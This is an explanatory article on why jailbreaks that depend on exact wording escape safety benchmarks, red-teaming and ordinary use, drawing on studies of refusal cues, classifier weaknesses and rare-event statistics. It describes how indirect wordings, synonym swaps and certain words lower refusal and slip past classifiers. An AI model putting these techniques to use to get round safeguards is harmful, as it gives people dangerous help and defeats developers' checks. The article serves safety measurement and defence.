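# Why jailbreaks that depend on exact phrasing escape safety tests and ordinary use

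## What is a jailbreak that depends on its phrasing?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The prompt may be one question or a long conversation, and the result may be instructions for a weapon, working code for a cyberattack or something much milder. Many jailbreaks still work when reworded, but a phrasing-specific jailbreak works in one wording, or a small family of wordings, and fails in most others with the same meaning. These jailbreaks are hard to measure because a tester can ask for the forbidden thing hundreds of times without finding the words that work.

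Wording can change whether a model answers a harmful request. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) put 647 harmful requests to an open model, Gemma-4-31B. The model answered 12 of them when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. An effect that large will show up in any test that varies its wording. The harder cases, and the main subject here, are jailbreaks where the wordings that work make up a tiny share of what people type. As a working definition, taken from Karne's grading rule, a reworded request has the same meaning if an answer to it counts as an answer to the original.

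### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model starts as a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This stage isn't designed to teach the model to refuse requests. Refusal comes mainly from later safety training, in which developers show the model harmful requests with suitable refusals, or have people and other models rate its answers and then adjust the network to favour the highly rated ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of what the example refusals contain, divides them into a short, formulaic statement of non-compliance and a rationale that gives the reason, such as illegality or physical harm. The rationale can name the act the user asked about or refer vaguely to "such a request". Either way, the model learns from a limited set of examples, each with its own wording. Some developers also train their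 models to reason about written policies, but they still have to test how far the refusals extend beyond the wordings in those examples.

Developers of the leading models add further safeguards around the model itself. One is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. First, a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer). Suspicious exchanges then go to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together because some answers look harmful only in light of the question. An earlier version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but refused an extra 0.38% of harmless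 queries. In a month of live traffic, the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Developers choose how strict to make such a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers are set to block, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A wider margin stops more harmful wordings but also frustrates more innocent users.

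OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the same two layers, trained refusals and system-level classifiers, and adds offline detection, which looks for misuse outside the live exchange. A wording that gets past the model may therefore still fail against the finished product, so it helps to ask which layers a reported jailbreak got past.

### How developers look for jailbreaks

The cheapest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Its main result is often the attack success rate, the share of tested harmful requests that end in a recorded success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports a test of this kind. Attacker models wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in producing Astra's training data. Including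 that attacker helps distinguish general robustness from familiarity with one attacker's style. But the set is still fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test wordings outside it.

In red-teaming, people or other models (automated red-teaming) deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. The searcher can learn from each refusal. In a second test, OpenAI used attackers that read the model's replies and changed strategy over several turns. When the attackers had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran both tests on the main model without its production safeguards, so the scores cover only one layer of protection.

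Anthropic reports that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming its newer classifiers, with 198,000 attempts, turned up one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate depends on what those red-teamers chose to type, so a different group would find the same flaw more or less often.

All of these tests need a judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a harmful success. The number of phrasings found to work therefore depends on the judge. Karne used a pipeline of models to sort answers into complied, refused and deflected, and had two people check the labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning could move the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points.

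### Rare wordings, narrow gains and unreliable prompts

People call a jailbreak "narrow" or "limited" for largely unrelated reasons. It may work in only a few wordings, it may unlock only a few harmful behaviours, or it may work only occasionally even when the same prompt is repeated word for word. To see the difference, suppose a bookshop owner has trained the assistant on the shop's website not to tell customers the endings of crime novels, the date of the next sale or the answers to the weekly quiz.

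Suppose the assistant reveals any of these secrets whenever a customer's question ends with "asks my aunt in Leeds", but refuses if it ends with "asks my aunt in York" or "my aunt in Leeds is asking". This jailbreak is phrasing-specific, but it is perfectly reliable when the wording is exact. Because it works for every secret, it is also a universal jailbreak within the shop, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

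Suppose instead that the assistant guards everything except the answer to quiz question seven, which it always gives to anyone who asks, in any words. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one or a few harmful behaviours but works however the request is worded.

In a third shop, the assistant refuses 99 times in 100 and answers the other time, whatever the secret and however the question is worded. The only way to improve the chance of getting an answer is to ask repeatedly.

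Each assistant has only one of the three limitations, so none of them implies another. They can also occur together, as they would if only the aunt in Leeds worked, only for question seven, and only on one try in fifty. The differences affect what the owner finds when testing with 300 ordinary questions. The unreliable assistant should leak about three times. The assistant with the quiz fault will leak if question seven is on the list. The assistant with the weakness for Leeds will almost certainly pass.

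Published terms for jailbreaks mostly describe the range of behaviour they unlock. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model after a reported bypass. Anthropic then distinguished minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones. Its draft severity scale has one axis for breadth and another for the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into an attack. Needing many retries lowers the score on the second axis. The draft also refers to a technique that is ["narrow or unreliable"](Anthropic).

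None of the scale's four axes measures how few wordings work. The closest is discoverability, which measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A phrase that customers would almost never type by chance still gets the top discoverability score once someone posts it on a public forum. Claims about universal jailbreaks don't specify how much the wording matters either. Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and said in the same statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal ones.

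### Phrasing frequency and elicitation probability

Two quantities measure these distinctions. The phrasing frequency, *q*, is the share of queries in a given population that use a wording that works. The elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the harmful behaviour.

The second quantity exists because a chat model does not usually give one fixed answer to a prompt. At each step it computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software draws one at random, so identical prompts can lead to a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the formal definition. For a prompt *x*, let *o* be an answer drawn from the model, and let *B*(*o*) equal 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

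*p*(*x*) = E[*B*(*o*)],

the average of *B* over all the answers the model might give. They found that many prompts have a small but non-zero *p*, often below 0.01, including prompts that the model refuses on most draws. A handful of samples will usually miss this. Karne drew eight answers per prompt, a generous number by the standards of the field, and a prompt with *p* = 0.01 would still yield eight harmless answers about 92% of the time.

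The chance that an ordinary query causes a failure is roughly *q* × *p*, where *q* is the chance that the query uses a working phrasing and *p* is the chance that the model then produces the harmful answer. If one query in a million uses a working phrasing, and that phrasing succeeds half the time, one query in two million fails. A test of a thousand such queries has about one chance in 2,000 of finding a failure, while a billion queries would produce about 500 failures. Both sizes are realistic, since Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day.

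The word "roughly" covers an assumption. Written out in full, the chance of failure is

*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀,

where *p* is now the average over the working phrasings and *p*₀ the average over all the rest. The short form holds only while the second term is much smaller than the first. In the example just given, a background rate *p*₀ of one in a million would produce twice as many failures as the special phrasing does, and someone counting failures would mostly be counting those.

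The value of *q* also depends on who is using the model. It is close to zero among ordinary customers and close to one among people who have all copied the same phrase from a forum. It depends, too, on what counts as working. Jones and colleagues set a threshold and count the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds it, so a lower threshold gives a larger *q*.

Multiplying *q* by *p* gives the average failure rate, which hides a difference that matters a good deal to an attacker. Suppose one flaw has a *q* of one in a million and a *p* of 1, while another has both at one in a thousand. Ordinary users meet the two flaws equally often. But an attacker who knows the right wording succeeds on the first attempt with the first flaw and needs about a thousand attempts on average with the second.

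### Sensitivity that nobody planted

A phrasing-specific jailbreak can look like a backdoor, which is a trigger that someone deliberately plants during training. They add examples in which a chosen word or string comes before the unwanted behaviour, and ordinary examples with neither, so the model learns to link the two. Researchers also plant triggers in experiments to test whether a search can find them.

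A model can be sensitive to phrasing without anyone having planted a trigger. Karne's requests contained no trigger, only plainer or softer language. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that harmful requests were refused every time when phrased as commands and 98% of the time when phrased as statements, the highest rates of any grammatical form tested. Harmless requests were also mistakenly refused most often in these two forms, 25% of the time for commands and 30% for statements. This pattern is consistent with grammar contributing to refusal independently of what the user wants.

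Planted triggers are much easier to measure than natural sensitivity to phrasing. An experimenter who plants a trigger knows which words work, can count how often they occur in any collection of queries, and can check whether a red team found them. When the sensitivity is natural, nobody has a list of the phrasings that work. There may not even be a clear line between those that work and those that fail, because elicitation probabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a search finds no working phrasings, researchers have no known set to check whether it missed any.

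## Why does one wording succeed where another with the same meaning fails?

A model learns to refuse largely from example requests, and training on each one makes refusal more likely after that specific text. Any feature of the text that helps predict the refusal can become partly responsible for triggering it. These features include the request's harmful aim, but also a violent noun, a demanding tone or a stock opening phrase. If they nearly always occur together, the examples don't determine which of them should matter.

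When a request has a harmful aim but lacks the other features that usually accompany one, the model's tendency to refuse is weaker, while everything else it has learned still favours a helpful answer. If the tendency to help is stronger, the model answers. Wording the same request with more of the familiar cues strengthens the tendency to refuse enough that the model declines. How much refusal depends on such cues varies between models and has to be measured.

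### An explanation from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but some prompts make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. The original training text is far more varied than the safety examples, so a model can understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse. Their examples of this ranged from encoding the text to simply replacing a sensitive word with a synonym.

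"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 jailbreak techniques on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. Without any technique, GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts and Claude answered none. An attacker who could choose any technique for each prompt could get either model to answer all 32. Wording made a difference. One technique that told the model how to begin its answer worked on 22% of the prompts with GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the prescribed opening with a plain greeting. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other techniques still worked on it.

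Both models are long obsolete, and so are those success rates. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data, so their two failure modes remained hypotheses, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still starts from them and refines them. Mismatched generalisation is the more useful of the two here because it predicts that refusals learned on one set of wordings won't extend to every other wording the model understands.

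### Harmless words as refusal cues

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues studied what a model learns from the harmless parts of harmful training requests. They had another model remove the harmful aim from each request and leave the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They call what remains "refusal triggers".

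Their training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = *α* × (error on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − *α*) × (error on harmless requests paired with answers).

The model was a version of Llama 3 that refused almost no requests, and it initially refused only 3.6% of the leftovers. After training on harmful requests alone (*α* = 1), it refused all of them. With most of the weight on ordinary harmless requests (*α* = 0.2), it still refused 71%. Xue and colleagues then rewrote the leftovers in three steps, each further from the training text, and refusals fell to 71%, 64% and 45%. The last step also dropped some details, so the change in wording can't explain the whole decline.

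The remedy they tested supports the same explanation. For the harmless half of the training data, they used either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or just 248 examples built from the leftovers. The model trained with the ordinary instructions refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, while the one trained with the leftovers refused 1%. But attack success on one harmful benchmark also rose, from 1.4% to 8.0%. Even so, the model could evidently learn to disregard a cue once the same cue appeared in requests it should answer.

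All of this concerns harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. The natural converse is that the model will answer harmful requests that lack the cues, but this needs its own test.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne's September 2026 study, the source of the previous section's opening example, is the most direct such test. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and compared three wordings of each: indirect, with the aim implied; direct, with the aim stated plainly; and blunt, with nothing softened. Karne kept the original wording at whichever level it fitted and had a model write the other two. Two models, one of which had also done the rewriting, checked that the aim had stayed the same and that the levels were clearly distinct. Of the 647 requests, 242 needed more than one attempt.

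A request counted as answered if at least one of eight sampled responses complied. Karne ran the main experiment on Gemma-4-31B and repeated it on a second open model, Qwen3-32B.

| Wording | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 (52.6%) | 482 (74.5%) |
| Direct | 71 (11.0%) | 114 (17.6%) |
| Blunt | 12 (1.9%) | 27 (4.2%) |

Gemma refused 344 requests all eight times when they were worded bluntly, but answered them at least once when they were worded more softly. For 284 of these, it also refused the direct wording every time and answered only the indirect one. The benchmarks' own wordings were mostly direct or blunt, and Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests as the benchmarks worded them.

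A softer wording might make a request milder, in which case the model would be right to answer it. To check this, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. Two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 flipped requests, or 86%. Two people then read a sample of 200 answers beside the original requests, without being told that the model might have seen a different wording, and judged whether each answer delivered what the request asked for in a usable form. One said yes for all 198 answers they rated, the other for 194 of 200.

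That answers most of the objection, since an answer to a milder question should not have fully answered the original. Part of the objection still holds, because a soft wording may be better evidence than a blunt one that the person asking has an innocent purpose. A model could reasonably take that into account, although the harmful information is the same whoever receives it.

Two human annotators also checked the rewrites in 100 sets of three versions. They judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the softest in 88% and 83%. They had much more trouble telling direct from blunt, and reproduced the full order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The big drop between indirect and direct wording is therefore better supported than the smaller one between direct and blunt.

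Changes inside the model fit the idea of learned cues. Karne compared Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction that separates the two, then measured how far along it each request fell. The flipped requests moved 3.8 standard deviations towards the harmless side between their blunt wording and the softest wording that drew an answer, with the standard deviation taken from ordinary prompts. The change in wording therefore lowered the model's internal measure of harm as well as changing whether it answered.

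Safety classifiers had much the same weakness. Karne set four of them to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, and they let through between 153 and 321 of the 344 flipped requests. Karne could test the cause in one of them, Qwen3Guard, by leaving the text of the indirect requests alone and adding the average difference between indirect and blunt wording to the classifier's activations. Among requests Gemma answers, the share Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. It rose to 96% when the difference was computed from harmless requests alone.

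Retraining that classifier showed how such a cue can form. When Karne trained it on all three wordings of harmful requests, it caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests worded indirectly, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data cut those false alarms to 1.1%, while the classifier still caught 89% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers.

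The experiment doesn't isolate a single cue, because "indirect" covers requests softened with a hypothetical, a third party or a pretext. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the direct versions were shorter than the blunt ones and the indirect versions were longer than both. Every request was a single message in English.

### Single words that raise or lower refusal

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested how single words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered and added one alarming but irrelevant word to each. Every model's refusal rate rose, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In the model they studied most closely, refusals rose even on prompts where the model could identify the irrelevant word when asked in a separate chat.

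Replacing the most alarming word in a prompt with a synonym made refusal less likely. On harmless prompts that a model had refused, a single replacement lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing a neutral word changed it by at most 2. On harmful prompts, the reduction was 8 to 23 points. The method could handle only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter, no synonym kept the meaning without also suggesting harm, which limits how far synonyms can go.

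Refusals fell, but the harmfulness of the responses, as graded by a model, rose by no more than 4 points. Many of the replies that replaced refusals were therefore probably of little use to an attacker, and counting refusals alone would have overstated the danger.

To score words in bulk, Zhang and colleagues added either alarming words or matched neutral words to the same prompts and compared each model's internal state just before it began to answer. The average difference gave a direction for each model. In all eight models, pushing the internal state one way along this direction increased refusal, and pushing it the other way reduced it. They then measured how far each of 71,583 words shifted one model's internal state along its direction.

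The resulting list would have been hard to guess. The researchers had picked 24 words by hand that they expected to make a model less likely to refuse, such as educational and professional terms, but no group of them lowered refusal. Words that name a literary tone lowered it by 19 points on harmful prompts. A red team that tries only the wordings it expects to work could miss such a weakness. The lists also differed between models, with rank correlations from 0.29 to 0.81, so a wording that gets past one model may fail on another. The study doesn't show that safety training caused the sensitivity, and it used models, with no human check, to confirm that the synonyms kept the meaning.

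*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a much smaller effect of wording than Karne did. It removed alarming words from harmful requests while keeping their tone and phrasing fixed. One model still refused every request. A weaker one refused 66% of the originals and 59% of the stripped versions, but only 12% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. In these models, refusal depended mainly on the harm in the request and only slightly on vocabulary. The two results are compatible because a request without alarming words can still state its aim plainly, which Karne's indirect versions did not do.

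Models may also differ in what triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested four models and found that refusal tracked harm in two and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A list of the cues that trigger refusal in one model is therefore at best a rough guide to another.

### Why one successful jailbreak says little about the next

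If all jailbreaks worked by removing the same cues, a detector could learn from known examples and recognise new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods against five open models. They trained probes on each model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

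On attack methods in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the training data in turn. On the missing method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The probes transferred better only on a model with little safety training.

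The internal features that predict success for one family of attacks often give wrong predictions for another. These features also affect whether the model complies, since Kirch and colleagues could make it comply more or less often by using the probes to alter its activations. For phrasing-specific jailbreaks, this means that explicitness is one of several routes past refusal. A developer who has closed that route has learned little about the others, just as Claude v1.3's resistance to role play in 2023 was no guide to its resistance to anything else.

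### Do working phrasings form regions or isolated points?

A wording may work because it belongs to a large group of similar wordings that also work, or because of details that almost any edit would destroy. Testers are much more likely to find the first kind. If 60% of the paraphrases of a request work, the chance that five random ones all fail is about 1%. If one in 100,000 works, five thousand random attempts will find one only about 5% of the time. Testers can also sometimes find the first kind gradually. If they see answers become more common as the wording softens, they can keep softening it, but an isolated wording has no partly successful neighbors to guide them.

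Some jailbreaks are certainly close to points. Early automated attacks added a string of characters, often meaningless, that a computer had optimised to defeat one model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formalises how fragile they are. For a harmful goal *G* and an added string *S*, the string is *k*-unstable if, for any altered string *S*′,

the attack fails with *S*′ ⟺ *d*(*S*, *S*′) ≥ *k*,

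where *d* counts the positions at which the two strings differ. Put simply, changing *k* characters breaks it. This fragility suggested a defence called SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the responses.

The defence does little against prompts that work through their meaning. When *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested it on such prompts, the average attack success rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.3% with no defence. These jailbreaks don't depend on exact characters, but they could still depend on exact phrasing, since a sentence can still work with many typing errors and yet fail when someone rewrites it.

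Karne's results suggest regions at that level too. The rewriting model got no feedback about which wordings Gemma would answer, yet about 53% of its indirect rewrites of harmful requests worked, if one compliant answer in eight is enough for a wording to count. The phrasing frequency *q* from the previous section was therefore about 0.53 among these rewrites. But each request had only one indirect version, so the same figure would result if half the requests had wide regions of working wordings and the rest had none, or if every request had working and failing wordings in roughly equal numbers.

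Telling these possibilities apart requires testing many rewordings of the same prompt. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from small open models, 50 for each model, and generated 19 variants of each prompt. Ten were paraphrases, two were translations, and the rest changed punctuation, capital letters, spelling or grammar. The four models tested refused only 18% to 40% of the originals and variants combined. Most rewordings therefore still got past refusal, though the refusal rate doesn't measure how many of the responses were harmful.

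This is good evidence that wide regions exist, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are, because Canesse and colleagues found their failures by running a fixed pool of 15,314 prompts. Such a pool is far more likely to land in a wide region than to hit a point. (The section on benchmarks covers what else these pools leave out.) Some of the failures may not depend on phrasing. A small model that has never learned to refuse a certain request will answer it almost however it is worded, which makes the jailbreak narrow rather than phrasing-specific.

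In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to map where models fail. They placed prompts on a grid of 625 cells according to how indirect each prompt was and how much authority it claimed, then used 15,000 queries on each model to look for the most harmful result in every cell. In Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 cells they filled contained a failure, forming an almost continuous region. In GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of the 227 filled cells contained a failure, with safe cells scattered among them. They found no failures in GPT-5-Mini.

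The map may make regions look more uniformly vulnerable than they are. Each cell records only the worst prompt found there, so a cell where one phrasing works looks the same as a cell where every phrasing works. Neighbouring cells may also contain quite different harmful requests. Only scores above 0.50 counted as failures, and GPT-5-Mini's worst score was exactly 0.50, so its lack of failures depends on where Munshi and colleagues set the threshold.

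For larger commercial models, the published evidence is thinner. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, with three wordings of each. Two Claude models behaved consistently across the wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75%. Many of the requests were easy to judge, which raises these figures, and some of the inconsistency may come from chance variation between answers rather than from wording. With three wordings, a request can be refused only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the time, so almost none would fall between 40% and 60% however gradual the boundary between answering and refusing was. Gondil's finding that almost none did is therefore weak evidence for the sharp boundaries the paper infers from it.

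*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a better sign that the boundaries are sharp. From a shared pool of 7,664 benchmark prompts, its screening left between 9 and 144 per model that drew a mixture of refusals and answers. If most prompts are either always refused or always answered, a tester has few near misses to learn from and can't tell from a refusal how close the prompt was to a phrasing that works. In a deployed product, the boundary may also depend on a separate classifier. On one set of harmless but alarming prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A phrasing has to get past both, and the set of wordings that do can be much smaller than the set that gets past either one alone.

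## How likely are ordinary queries to hit a rare phrasing?

The answer depends on the number of queries and on the phrasing frequency *q*. Suppose each query is an independent draw from the same population, and the phrasing works every time (*p* = 1). One query misses the phrasing with probability 1 − *q*, so *N* queries all miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)ᴺ.

The formula applies to anything that random sampling might miss. *CITE* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling answers from a language model, uses it to bound the probability of answers that haven't appeared yet.

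A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one hit must bring the chance of missing down to 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)ᴺ = 0.05 gives

*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*.

The approximation works because log(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q* when *q* is small, and log(0.05) is about −3. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact formula to calculate how many trials must pass without an event before it can be treated as practically absent. For a frequency of 1 in 100, the exact formula gives 299 trials and the approximation gives 300.

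If *q* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including the phrasing. Running a new test of that size every day for a year would still miss it 69% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3 million queries. But 100 million queries to the deployed model should contain the phrasing about 100 times.

### What a clean test rules out

Testers have usually seen no failures and want to know how large *q* could still be. If *q* were above 3/*N*, they would see no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/*N* is a 95% upper bound on *q*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form as −log(*α*)/*N*, where *α* is the risk of error the tester accepts. The 99% bound is 4.6/*N*.

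Medical researchers have long used such bounds for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. Engineers have the same difficulty with critical software, because it takes a very large number of trials to show by testing that a failure is extremely rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 on this point.

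| Queries tested | Chance of at least one hit if *q* is one in a million | 95% upper bound on *q* if there are no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 333 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 1 in 33 million |

A test of 1,000 queries that produces no harmful answers is therefore compatible with a *q* of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 harmful answers in 100 million queries. It's also compatible with 100 harmful answers in 100 million, or with none.

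A small public trial, or beta test, improves on this only modestly. If 5,000 people send 40 messages each, their 200,000 messages have an 18% chance of including a one-in-a-million phrasing. A beta test has the advantage of real users, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can't account for later changes in what people ask.

### Phrasings that work only some of the time

When the elicitation probability *p* is below 1, the chance of a harmful answer per query falls to about *q* × *p*, so the number of queries needed rises to about 3/(*q* × *p*). If *q* is one in a million and *p* is 0.01, that number is 300 million. If the judge detects only half the harmful answers, the number doubles to 600 million.

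The tester could instead send each prompt *k* times. The chance that a randomly chosen prompt then reveals the flaw is

*q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ].

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, the part in square brackets is 63%. The tester needs about 4.7 million different prompts instead of 300 million, but must collect 470 million answers. Repeating prompts is worthwhile when realistic prompts are scarce and answers are easy to collect. If new prompts take no effort to obtain, it is always better to use the next query on a new one.

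Repeated sampling exposes failures that a single attempt misses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, drew 100 answers to each harmful request without changing its wording. The attack success rate was 50% when another model judged the answers and 100% when the researchers used keyword matching. Even the lower rate shows that *p* can be well above zero when the first answer is a refusal. But it gives no information about *q*, because the researchers chose the requests.

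### How much wording a test leaves unseen

Testers can't practically try every wording. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) explain in *Blind-Spot Mass*, for machine learning in general, that when several features of a situation can vary separately, the number of possible situations is the product of the number of options for each feature. If a request has ten places where the writer can choose among five interchangeable expressions, it has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible wordings. With twelve such places, it has about 244 million. Many of these wordings will affect the model in the same way, but the tester doesn't know in advance which differences matter.

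People use some wordings far more than others, so a more useful quantity is the share of future queries whose wording is new to the tester. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, estimates this share from the patterns that have appeared exactly once:

unseen share ≈ *f*₁/*N*,

where *f*₁ is the number of patterns seen once and *N* is the number of queries.

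If a developer sorts 10,000 logged queries into patterns and finds 1,200 patterns that occur only once, the developer can estimate that 12% of future queries will follow a pattern missing from the log. The reason is that a query drawn at random from the log can stand in for a new one. Its pattern is missing from the other 9,999 queries only if it is one of the 1,200, which has a 12% chance.

The unseen share depends heavily on what counts as a pattern. It will be close to 100% if a pattern is an exact wording, since most long queries will be unique, but it may be close to zero if a pattern is a broad topic. Pal and colleagues saw this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to 14 types of activity produced 78 distinct states, and more of the data then fell into states with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the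 data fell into states with fewer than five examples.

Good–Turing is also too imprecise to detect one-in-a-million events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the estimate is off by no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*).

At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 queries, so the true share in the example could be from 7% to 17%. For a million queries, the margin is still half a percentage point, which is about 5,000 times as large as a *q* of one in a million. The estimate's relative accuracy is good when rare patterns together make up a substantial share of the total, as they often do in language, but it can be poor when the tail shrinks quickly. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method achieves good relative accuracy for every distribution.

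An unseen wording is also usually harmless. If the 10,000 queries in the example were a random sample and produced no failures, the rule of three limits *q* × *p* to 3 in 10,000, far below the 12% of queries with new patterns. Good–Turing is more informative when a developer applies it to jailbreak attempts alone. If 60 of 400 logged attempts each follow a pattern that appears only once in the log, about 15% of the next attempts should follow patterns the developer hasn't seen. This estimate covers only attempts the developer can recognise, which may exclude the ones that matter most.

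### Why everyday queries are a poor sample

The arithmetic so far assumes that queries are drawn independently from the population that will use the model. Everyday queries violate this assumption in several ways, most of which make it less reassuring to find no failures.

Few people ask for anything harmful. Suppose one query in 1,000 is a harmful request, and one in 1,000 of those uses a working phrasing. Then *q* is one in a million among all queries but one in 1,000 among harmful requests, so a tester with 3,000 representative harmful requests would be about as likely to find a working phrasing as one with 3 million everyday queries. Representative requests are hard to write, though, because testers may not word things as real attackers do.

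Logged queries also repeat one another. WildChat is a public dataset of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in WildChat's later data that coincided with a surge of templated conversations, which look more like a program's output than something people typed. Removing the templated conversations it could identify cut the spikes by more than half. A log of 100,000 queries made up of 1,000 wordings, each repeated 100 times, is little more useful than 1,000 queries for finding a new phrasing, and the repeats help only if *p* is low.

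After a refusal, ordinary users often give up or ask about something else, while attackers reword the request and try again. Attackers use what they learned from the last attempt, so the attempts aren't independent, and the chance of success can rise as they continue. Even if no jailbreak succeeds in a sample of ordinary queries, we can't use that sample to bound how often attackers will succeed.

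Finally, a person who gets a harmful answer may not report it. Suppose a phrasing comes up 100 times in 100 million queries and works half the time, and 1% of the people who receive a harmful answer report it. The developer would receive 0.5 reports on average, with about a 61% chance of receiving none. Someone who wanted the answer has a good reason not to report it, so the reporting rate may be lower for the most serious cases.

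### Jailbreak attempts in real conversations

Published counts of jailbreaks in real use vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. The largest comes from *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which classed 73,941 of 2,224,629 public conversations (3.3%) as unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 (1.6%) as successful ones.

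These labels depend on toxicity scores from automated classifiers. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. An abusive rant therefore counts as an attempt, while a polite request for weapon instructions may not. The data also include prompts from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker convention, where people tried to break the models.

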